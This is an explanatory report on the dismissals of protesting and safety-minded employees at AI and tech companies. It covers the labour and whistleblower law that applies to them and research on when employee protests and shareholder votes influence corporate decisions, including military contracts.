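| Google, April 2024 | 28 people, then more than 20 others | Protests inside offices over Project Nimbus | Disruption and obstructing colleagues | Labour board charge; no known ruling |
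| OpenAI, April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Shared a document with outside researchers and sent the board a memo criticising security | Leaking information | None known |
| Microsoft, October 2024 | Hossam Nasr and Abdo Mohamed | Held a vigil at headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza | Breach of internal policy | No known ruling |
| Microsoft, April and May 2025 | Ibtihal Aboussad and Joe Lopez | Interrupted company events | Misconduct | No known ruling |
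| Microsoft, August 2025 | Four people | Camped at headquarters or occupied Brad Smith's office | Serious breaches of policy and safety concerns | No known ruling |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Ahmed Shahrour | Posted internal messages against Nimbus and handed out leaflets | Misuse of company resources | No known ruling |
| OpenAI, about 1 October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang | Worked on safety, two of them on an investigation involving outside evaluators | Breach of rules on sensitive information | None known |

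Thousands of employees have signed letters since 2018, and none of these companies said it had dismissed anyone for signing one. Most of those who lost their jobs had also organised colleagues, caused a disruption or, according to the company, mishandled information.

### Speech, disruption and occupation

Employers have their strongest case for dismissing people who occupy offices. Google said that the 2024 protesters had physically impeded colleagues and kept them out of its facilities. Those colleagues had not agreed to take part, and security staff can't know in advance whether a crowd will stay peaceful. Smith told reporters that the protesters who occupied his office in 2025 had hidden mobile phones there as crude listening devices. The organisers of the Google protest said the company had also dismissed people who were only standing nearby. Google replied that it had confirmed that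 everyone it dismissed was involved.

Few employers would keep someone who interrupted a speech to shout at the chief executive in front of customers, but quieter protests are harder to judge. Microsoft fired Nasr by phone the day after the vigil, according to In These Times. He and Mohamed said the event resembled charity campaigns the company allowed. If so, Microsoft objected more to the subject of the gathering than to its form. Microsoft gave few details, citing privacy.

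Employers have a different argument when they accuse someone of mishandling information. A lab's model designs are worth billions of dollars to a competitor or a foreign government, and the lab could not protect them if each employee decided which secrets to share. But broad information rules are easy to enforce selectively. Most people who handle hundreds of documents will eventually break a rule, so a company that examines an organiser's records more closely than anyone else's will probably find a violation.

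Google dismissed four organisers in 2019, accusing them of violations such as accessing and sharing information from colleagues' work materials and calendars, according to KQED's *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize*. Silicon UK's *Google Settles Lawsuit With Fired Engineers* reports that three of them had publicly signed an August petition against working for immigration agencies, and that more than 200 employees had attended a demonstration at the company's San Francisco office shortly before the dismissals. The timing suggests retaliation, but it does not show that Google invented the violations.

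### Two accounts of the OpenAI dismissals

Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, to audit the breach independently, and Korbak was its technical contact, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

The three say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason:

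- Korbak heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and replied that "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni says a manager told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies leaking any.
- Wang says OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting work, she says, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it.

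In a joint letter on 8 October, the fired researchers also denied telling a news outlet about problems with monitoring OpenAI's new Astra model. They feared the company would use their dismissal to limit what outside auditors could see. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

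OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and would keep working with outside evaluators.

According to later reports, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another safety organisation (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs, and that police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer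 for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

That arrest helps explain why OpenAI was strict. Disappearing messages leave no record of what an employee disclosed, so they would worry a company that feared espionage even if it had no proof of a leak. But OpenAI had allowed Redwood and METR to examine internal records of the breach, so some contact with Redwood's researchers was a normal part of the work. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the three disclosed.

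Both accounts could be partly true. Employees may break a real rule, and managers may punish them more harshly because they have been troublesome. Aschenbrenner described something like this after OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the company told him that his memo to the board was the reason he was fired rather than just warned.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

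### When US labour law protects a protest

Most American employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them at any time, for almost any reason or none. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. To challenge a dismissal, a protester therefore has to rely on a specific law that forbids the employer's reason.

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is the law that usually applies to employee protests. It gives employees, with or without a union, a right to act collectively to improve their working conditions, which lawyers call protected concerted activity (Claims Journal, 2026). The Act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, so it probably would not have protected Gebru and Mitchell, who jointly led a team, or many of the directors and vice presidents who signed Google's 2026 letter on classified work.

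The employees must also act together. An engineer who complains only for herself doesn't meet this requirement, but one who speaks for colleagues or tries to organise them does.

When the law does not protect a protest over a product, the most common reason is that the protest does not concern the employees' interests as employees. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld a television station's dismissal of technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of its broadcasts. The technicians were in a labour dispute with the station, but the leaflets did not mention it. In 1978 the Court took a broader view of employees' interests and protected a union newsletter that discussed the minimum wage, although the employer did not set that wage.

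How a petition is written can therefore decide whether the law protects the people who sign it. Suppose engineers write that a drone contract will kill civilians and that their company should cancel it. They are criticising a customer, and the company could probably dismiss them lawfully. If they write instead that nobody should have to build weapons against their conscience, or that managers have threatened colleagues who objected, they are also discussing their own work. Their claim to legal protection would be much stronger, even if they wanted the same contract cancelled.

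Google settled the labour board's complaint before a judge could decide whether the law protected workers who opposed a government customer. Berland thought the complaint had established that workers could "speak to issues of ethical business", but a complaint is only an accusation by the board's lawyers.

Even employees with a protected aim can lose protection because of how they protest. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could dismiss workers who had seized its factory in a sit-down strike, even though the employer had broken labour law. A short, peaceful sit-in at an executive's office is less extreme than holding a factory for days, but the ruling is still a serious obstacle for employees who refuse to leave.

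Finally, the board's lawyers must show that the protest was a reason for the dismissal. The company can still win by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for example because it had always dismissed people for the same breach of data rules.

California, where Google and OpenAI are based, also forbids employers from controlling or punishing employees' political activities. This law could help employees whose protest is unrelated to working conditions, but it doesn't give them the right to occupy a building.

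### How long a labour case takes

A dismissed employee has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). Its regional staff investigate, and its general counsel decides whether to issue a complaint. If the general counsel refuses, the employee cannot take the same claim to court. A complaint goes to an administrative judge, next to the board's members if either side objects, and then to a federal appeals court.

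The Google organisers' charge dates from 5 December 2019, according to the NLRB's *Google, LLC an Alphabet Inc., a single employer* (2019). The board's lawyers took a year to issue a complaint. Masmoudi (2022) reports that Google then resisted handing over internal documents, and that the judge ordered it to produce more than 1,500 it had tried to withhold as privileged. Berland reached a private settlement in 2021. Google settled with the others in March 2022, 27 months after the charge, without a ruling on whether it had broken the law.

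Google said it was pleased to avoid "years of legal proceedings", according to KTVZ. But Masmoudi quotes Spiers as saying there was "no real recourse" against a company prepared to defend its dismissals in court.

The possible penalties do little to deter a large company from contesting a case. The National Labor Relations Board can order it to reinstate an employee with back pay but cannot impose punitive damages, a former board attorney told Fortune (2021). The board also subtracts what the person has earned elsewhere from the back pay, so an engineer who finds an equally well-paid job within a month may be owed very little. By the time the case ends, the protest that led to the dismissal will probably be over.

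SpaceX dismissed eight employees in 2022 for circulating a letter that criticised Elon Musk. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) issued a complaint in 2024 but dropped the case in February 2026, leaving the employees with nothing from the board, according to Engadget's *The NLRB just gave up on SpaceX workers*. SpaceX had sued, arguing that the board's structure was unconstitutional, and in August 2025 an appeals court agreed that it was probably unlawful, according to Fox Business' *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action*.

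The board dropped the case because officials had decided that SpaceX fell under the agency that oversees labor relations at railways and airlines. The law that agency applies lacks equivalent protections for collective protest. SpaceX now owns xAI, and if xAI's staff are treated the same way, they will have weaker rights than employees at the other frontier labs.

### Whistleblower laws for AI staff

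Labour law helps people who protest together. Whistleblower laws can also protect someone who reports a danger alone, but only if the report is about the right subject and goes to the right person.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is the main state law written for frontier labs. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large labs must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

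Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final version covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not normally cover a contractor, or a sales engineer who learns that a customer is misusing a model. A narrow group is easier for a company to identify and train, but it excludes many people who might discover a problem by accident.

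The law protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who have the power to investigate. METR and Redwood are private organisations, so talking to them does not by itself qualify for protection. Even if the OpenAI researchers' account is correct, their claim would be stronger with evidence that the company punished them for raising the same concerns internally.

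Employees outside the safety teams can still use general state laws. California protects workers who report illegal conduct to the authorities or a superior. New York also protects those who report lawful activities that they reasonably believe pose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Neither law does much to protect an employee who thinks selling a surveillance tool is immoral but legal and not physically dangerous.

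By autumn 2026, the United States had no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. A bipartisan bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover reports of dangers to public safety even when no law has been broken. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand and pass such proposals. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards had stalled by the end of September.

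Existing securities law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. This has included staff at Anthropic and SpaceX since the two companies listed in 2026. They could rely on that law if they told regulators that their company had misled investors about its safety tests, but not if they thought it had described its tests honestly and should have done more of them.

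### How Britain differs

Once someone has worked for a British employer for two years, the employer needs a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss them. That period falls to six months in January 2027. An employer can fairly dismiss a protester for serious misconduct, but it has to explain the accusation and let the employee answer. Korbak describes a meeting with no written reasons, after which a guard took his badge. A dismissal like that would be difficult to defend before a British employment tribunal.

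The law protects whistleblowers from their first day of employment, and it covers reports of dangers to health and safety even where nobody has broken a rule. Disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions than reports to an employer or regulator.

British law is less helpful to employees who want to strike over their employer's choice of customer. A lawful strike must be mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. DeepMind's staff would therefore be more likely to strike lawfully if they demanded the right to refuse military projects than if they tried to make Google cancel a contract.

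### Whether dismissals silence other employees

Several former OpenAI employees have described fear inside the company. The three researchers wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal was making current staff "afraid to speak". Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. They all had grievances against the company and, having left, can only report what colleagues tell them. Anonymous signatures are more direct evidence of fear. Many signers of Google's April 2026 letter withheld their names, and so did many signers of the July statement, even though two labs had endorsed it.

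Some employees have more reason to fear dismissal than others. Engineers on an H-1B work visa generally have 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor or leave the country, while a well-known researcher with offers from other labs risks much less.

Companies have also made it harder for employees to find one another. Google closed internal mailing lists after Maven, and in 2019 it issued guidelines that discouraged political debate at work. The NLRB's *Google* (2024) records the filing of a labour board charge alleging "coercive rules", which Google settled seven months later, in March 2025. Managers have a reasonable case for some limits, because many employees don't want political arguments in their inbox. But the same limits stop organisers from learning how many colleagues agree with them.

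According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, Bloomberg found that Microsoft had asked the FBI for help tracking protests, worked with local authorities to prevent them, flagged internal emails containing words such as "Gaza" and deleted some internal posts. Microsoft had said in May 2025 that it was trying to reduce unsolicited mass emails to employees about politics. Some contact with the police is understandable after people have entered an executive's office. Filtering emails by subject is harder to defend because it affects employees who have not disrupted anything.

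Google also seems to have monitored employee organisers. One person on the workers' side of the 2019 case told Vice that documents Google had to produce showed it had followed individual organisers "very closely". The reported phone checks at OpenAI may deter employees more than either, because they covered conversations that employees probably thought were private.

Yet dismissals have often brought a campaign more attention. Almost 2,700 Google employees signed a protest against Gebru's departure, and her paper became far better known than if Google had let her publish it. Microsoft dismissed Nasr in 2024, and No Azure for Apartheid held its largest protests the following year, with him as one of its main spokespeople. Many dismissed tech workers are still organising years later, according to In These Times.

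On 29 October, within a month of the OpenAI dismissals, 20 House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, used the case to argue that labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

None of the dismissed employees in the table is known to have returned to their former employer, despite this kind of publicity. They also lose access to internal documents and staff meetings, so a campaign that gains them as public speakers can no longer rely on them to see what the company is doing.

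Dismissals may have influenced how employees protest more than whether they protest. After Google dismissed about 50 people in 2024, its employees' main campaigns of 2026 used petitions, private lobbying and a union vote instead of occupations. Employees may have avoided occupations out of fear or because earlier ones had failed. Those failures were Alex Turner's reason for trying to persuade Jeff Dean.

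The effect on employees who never protest may matter more, though nobody can count the warnings they decide not to give. In their letter, the House Democrats cite a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Those employees spoke up before the October dismissals. Shareholders critical of Microsoft worry that its dismissals will discourage employees from reporting human rights abuses by customers.

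## What research says about when protests and advisory votes work

Single cases can support either a hopeful or a gloomy view of activism. A few researchers have looked for patterns across dozens or hundreds of cases. They largely agree on what gives employees and shareholders influence, but their methods show much less about how often pressure succeeds.

### Studies of employee protests

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reviewed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 and used theories of labour bargaining to explain their results. In these theories, one side has bargaining power if it can harm the other for failing to agree, while avoiding or withstanding harm itself. AI researchers had a lot of bargaining power in 2018 because companies needed their skills and could not easily replace them. They were also unusually willing to leave. In one small British survey, 16% of people working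 in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers.

Two larger studies use the Collective Action in Tech archive, whose creators searched news databases for words such as "petition" and "strike" near words such as "employee". In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) found that 25 of the more than 300 actions the archive recorded between 2010 and 2020 involved AI. Ten of the 25 opposed specific corporate contracts, and 19 included an open letter.

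Employees usually acted together when management had rejected their view of a harm and they had no other way to influence the decision. They argued that a system harmed them personally, that they should have a say in how others used their work, or that they understood its dangers because they worked closely with it. Employees protesting military contracts mostly made the second argument. A company can answer that it owns what its employees build, but that answer is harder to use against workers who are harmed personally, such as delivery drivers whose app sends them the wrong way down a one-way street.

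*Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) classified 150 actions from the archive using political scientist Gene Sharp's list of 198 methods of nonviolent protest. Letters and petitions made up 73 of the actions. Only 11 were protest strikes, and none was a strike by a majority of a company's staff.

In 2017 and 2018, a vocal 1% to 3% of a company's staff sometimes got what they wanted. Executives then learned that they could wait out the bad press after an open letter without much harm. Google's conduct supports this finding, since it gave way over Maven in 2018 but signed its 2026 contract on the day it received its employees' letter.

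How much pressure employees need also depends on what they ask for. Boag and colleagues borrow a rule from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey: "High concession costs require high power." In November 2018 more than 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and three months later Google stopped forcing employees to take such disputes to private arbitration. That change cost Google far less than leaving the defence market would have. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI also fits the rule, since the board made a major concession only when nearly the whole staff threatened to leave.

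A small group can sometimes have the same power if production depends on it. McAlevey's example is a pork factory where the workers who unloaded the pigs could stop the whole line. The nearest equivalent in the archive is the "Group of Nine", Google engineers who in 2018 refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between government data and other machines. Google needed the air gap to compete for sensitive military contracts. But the work was not very difficult and other engineers could have done it, so the nine had influence because colleagues respected them and executives did not want to alienate them.

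Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that social activism at a tech company made labour activism there more likely six months to a year later. Protesting together creates solidarity among employees and conflict with managers, which can lead employees to organise over their own jobs. DeepMind's union campaign followed a similar path. The statistical link may partly reflect workforces that were already unhappy, but it suggests that a failed protest can lead to a more durable organisation.

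*The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) describes growing insecurity at work and a lack of ways to hold employers to ethical standards. It draws on interviews with 44 American tech workers, all of whom had taken part in organising, so it cannot explain why most of their colleagues did not.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 disputes over AI, including many brought by students, patients and residents. Disputes ended quickly when the harm was obvious and one institution was clearly responsible and could easily switch to an alternative. For example, the British government withdrew an algorithm for grading school exams within the year. Strength in one respect did not make up for weakness in another, so a large coalition could still fail if nobody could enforce its demands. Pi and colleagues attribute the failure of the Project Nimbus protests to Google's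 contractual obligations and business interests.

### Belfield's predictions, six years later

Belfield also considered whether each source of employees' bargaining power would last.

| Expectation in 2020 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies that sell to the public would remain more sensitive to protest | Partly right: OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract after customers left, but few of Google's seemed to react to its deal |
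| Weak unions and secrecy agreements would continue to favour employers, with small improvements | Right: OpenAI released most former staff from its gag clause, but DeepMind's staff were still seeking union recognition |
| Skilled staff would stay hard to replace, unless companies moved from research to implementation | Right for leading researchers, but this gave them little control over contracts |
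| Employees' power would depend on whether demand for AI talent kept up with a growing supply | Mixed: labs competed for top researchers while layoffs weakened other engineers |
| A larger AI workforce might be less united, unless organising became normal | Less united on military work: about one in 20 Google employees signed in 2018 and one in 200 in 2026 |

The prediction about implementation came true in an unexpected way. Google needed its engineers to build software for Maven, so they could refuse to do the work. In 2026 it sold the Pentagon access to models it had already built for general use. Researchers who objected could stop working on Gemini altogether, but they had no separate military project to abandon.

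Belfield was too optimistic about employees' ability to block military work. The paper describes employees, managers and the government as "veto players", meaning that AI companies would work widely with the military only if all three agreed. Belfield expected the conditions behind this veto broadly to continue, but by spring 2026 managers at OpenAI and Google had reached agreements with the Pentagon despite their employees' objections. Belfield had recognised that the veto depended on employees staying united, and that supporters of military work might be more cohesive.

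The paper opens with Demis Hassabis's 2019 advice to AI researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disagreed with what a company did. Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori followed that advice at Hassabis's own lab in 2026, but Google's contract did not change.

### How boards respond to votes

The best evidence on advisory proposals comes from those that won a majority. Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben (2010), in *Board of directors' responsiveness to shareholders*, studied 620 such proposals from 1997 to 2004. The share that boards implemented almost doubled after 2002, to more than 40%. They found that boards responded mainly to the size of the vote, the influence of the sponsor and the type of request. The usual measures of good corporate governance did not predict which boards would act.

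Directors had a personal reason to comply. Those who carried out a majority's request were about a fifth less likely to lose their seats.

In late 2022 the investor network PRI asked sponsors and companies what had happened to 78 proposals that had won majorities that year. Sponsors said companies were fully carrying out 23% of them and partly carrying out 14%. These figures are misleadingly low, because one investor had filed 28 of the proposals and does not check what companies do afterwards. Of the 48 other proposals that sponsors assessed, they thought companies were at least partly carrying out 29, or 60%.

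Companies and sponsors often disagreed about what counted as compliance. ExxonMobil said it had fully met a request for a climate report, while the sponsor said the company had taken no action. At the gunmaker Sturm Ruger, 68.5% of votes supported a human rights impact assessment, the same kind of study that shareholders later requested from Palantir. The sponsor said Sturm Ruger had taken no action, and PRI found no public sign of any.

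None of the 78 proposals was about AI, and the AI proposals put to a vote since 2019 have mostly won far less than half the vote. Advisers and investor groups, including Glass Lewis, say a board should respond when at least 20% of votes go against its recommendation, but this does not show that boards do. Microsoft's two human rights proposals exceeded that level in 2025. If the size of the vote matters even among proposals that pass, a board probably feels less pressure from a 26% vote than from a majority.

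A losing vote may help more when employees are also pressing for the change. In 2019 Amazon employees backed a shareholder proposal on climate change. The proposal won about 30% of the vote. The employees kept campaigning, and Amazon later pledged to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement ten years early. Boag and colleagues credit the wider campaign for the pledge, so it is unclear how much the vote contributed.

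Making votes binding would not stop managers from weakening reforms. *Managerial Response to Shareholder Empowerment*, by Cuñat, Lü and Wu, studied changes in American law that made votes on one type of governance proposal binding. Managers adopted the reform before shareholders could propose it, but in a form that left them more control. A company that expected a binding vote on military customers might likewise write its own weaker policy first.

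A responsive board is not always a good thing. Gantchev and Giannetti found that shareholders sometimes approve poor proposals by mistake, and that directors may carry them out to protect their careers. Proposals were better for companies with well-informed shareholders, but it is difficult for shareholders to be well informed about secret military contracts.

### When an advisory vote tells managers anything

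In principle, a vote can influence even managers who do not fear it, by giving them new information. Levit and Malenko modeled this process mathematically in *Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals* (2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2011). They concluded that a vote informs managers only if the managers' interests are close enough to those of shareholders.

In a hypothetical company, 100 shareholders with equal stakes all want the company to do well. Each has a private opinion about whether a proposed report would help, and each opinion is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong. If everyone voted honestly, a manager with the same goal could learn a lot from the result.

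Now suppose the manager dislikes the proposal and will act only if 80 shareholders support it. A shareholder who privately thinks the report is a bad idea knows that one vote will matter only if exactly 79 of the other 99 vote in favour. If those 79 are voting honestly, they are probably right, so the doubtful shareholder should vote in favour too. Every other doubter can reason the same way. But if all the doubters vote yes, the result no longer reflects what shareholders think of the report, and the manager has no reason to follow it.

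A binding vote is less vulnerable to a hostile manager, who cannot raise the threshold, and it always conveys some information. When managers and shareholders want similar things, however, an advisory vote can convey more, because a manager can take 45% support seriously even though a binding rule would treat it as a defeat.

Levit and Malenko then add an activist investor who can threaten to replace the directors. This makes the advisory vote more informative only if the activist's interests differ substantially from those of other shareholders. One explanation is that replacing directors is expensive. An activist with the same interests as the other shareholders would pay to replace them only after overwhelming support for the proposal, so the threshold would stay too high. An activist who cared more about the proposal would act on weaker support, which gives ordinary shareholders a reason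 to vote honestly.

The nuns who filed the human rights proposal at Palantir clearly have different interests from most investors. But they cannot credibly threaten to replace a board the founders control, so they lack the power the activist has in the model.

Real votes on AI also differ from the model because shareholders want different things. An index fund may think a surveillance contract is good business while a religious investor thinks it is wrong, and sharing information would not make them agree. A board can then learn from the result how many investors are unhappy, but not who is right. Ertimur and colleagues found that larger votes and more influential sponsors get better results, which suggests that boards respond at least partly to pressure.

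### The cases nobody records

None of these studies can give a reliable success rate for activism. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan acknowledge that their archive includes only actions that news organisations reported, mostly in English. Seven American companies account for 58% of the entries. Boag and colleagues used the same archive, so their study does not independently confirm what the archive shows about the industry.

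News coverage can make protests look more effective than they are. Suppose employees hold 100 protests and ten succeed. If journalists report eight of the ten successes but only 27 of the 90 failures, an archive of news coverage will contain 35 protests with a success rate of 23%, more than twice the true rate of 10%.

Other omissions make activism look weaker. An executive who decides not to bid for a contract because the staff would object has no reason to announce it, and there may be no protest for a journalist to cover. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources and could not see what institutions had changed internally. In shareholder campaigns, some of the best results are missing from voting records because the sponsor withdraws the proposal after reaching a deal.

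Campaigners may also pick a company that depends on its public image because it is likely to give in, which raises their success rate. Or they may pick the largest military supplier because its work matters most, and fail more often. Comparing companies that faced protests with those that did not therefore does not separate the effect of the protest from the effect of how campaigners chose their targets.

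The archive also lists individual actions rather than following whole campaigns, so a concession that a company later withdraws can still look like a success. Readers can also easily credit the wrong cause. In a June 2020 letter, 250 Microsoft employees asked the company to stop working with Seattle's police. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's entry on the letter records that Microsoft then restricted face recognition, but IBM and Amazon announced similar decisions that same week.

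### Why one refusal rarely stops a buyer

Even a perfect record of companies' decisions would not show whether customers went without the technology, because that depends on why a supplier refused and how many other suppliers are available. The calculations below use illustrative figures, not estimates for any real contract.

A company that cares only about its own interests will refuse a contract if

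C > V + P

where C is the expected cost of accepting it in lost staff and reputation, V is the contract's value to the company, and P is the expected penalty for refusing.

Suppose a contract would bring in $100 million of profit, and refusing it carries a 10% risk of government retaliation costing $500 million. V is $100 million and P is $50 million. If management expects 20 researchers to resign, at a cost of $5 million each, and another $20 million of damage to the company's reputation, C is $120 million and management accepts the contract. It would refuse if it expected 30 resignations, which would raise C to $170 million. Without the threat of retaliation, 20 resignations would have been enough.

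V and P were both higher for Google in 2026 than for Maven, and C was probably lower because fewer employees objected. Pi and colleagues also found that how institutions weighed costs and benefits could matter as much as a protest's size or visibility.

The buyer goes without only if every capable supplier refuses. If five suppliers decide independently and each refuses half the time, the chance that all five refuse is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A campaign that made one of them certain to refuse would raise this only to about 6%.

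| Capable suppliers | Chance that all refuse if each refuses 50% of the time | If each refuses 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 13% | 51% |
| 5 | 3% | 33% |

Protests are therefore most likely to deprive a buyer of a technology when few companies can supply it. But the average willingness to refuse can be misleading, because if four suppliers nearly always refuse and the fifth never does, the buyer always gets the technology. An army that can build the system itself, or run a freely available model on its own computers, in effect has a supplier that never refuses.

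Coordination among suppliers can greatly change the result. If all five suppliers always made the same decision and refused half the time, the buyer would go without 50% of the time. If they decided together on half of all contracts and independently on the rest, the buyer would go without about 27% of the time. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" wanted this kind of coordination between Google and OpenAI. A government can also coordinate suppliers to accept its terms by demanding the same ones from all of them and punishing the first to refuse.

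Suppliers may also become more willing to sell after a competitor refuses, because the buyer is more desperate and the contract is worth more. If the chance of refusal fell from 50% for the first company to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for the next four, all five would refuse about 0.1% of the time. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the day the government broke with Anthropic, and a calculation that assumes each company decides independently would leave out that connection.

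A single refusal has more effect when switching suppliers is slow or expensive, even if another supplier is available. Suppose the buyer already uses one of the five companies and would need six months to replace it. There is a 47% chance that this company refuses and at least one of the other four accepts, so the expected interruption from switching is a little under three months.

The buyer may also prefer to compromise. If replacing a supplier would cost $100 million and accepting its limits would cost $60 million, the buyer should accept the limits. The Pentagon made the opposite choice with Anthropic and spent months moving its classified work to other models. A buyer that expects such costs has reason to keep several suppliers ready, or to deny the supplier the right to refuse in the contract, as Israel did with Nimbus.
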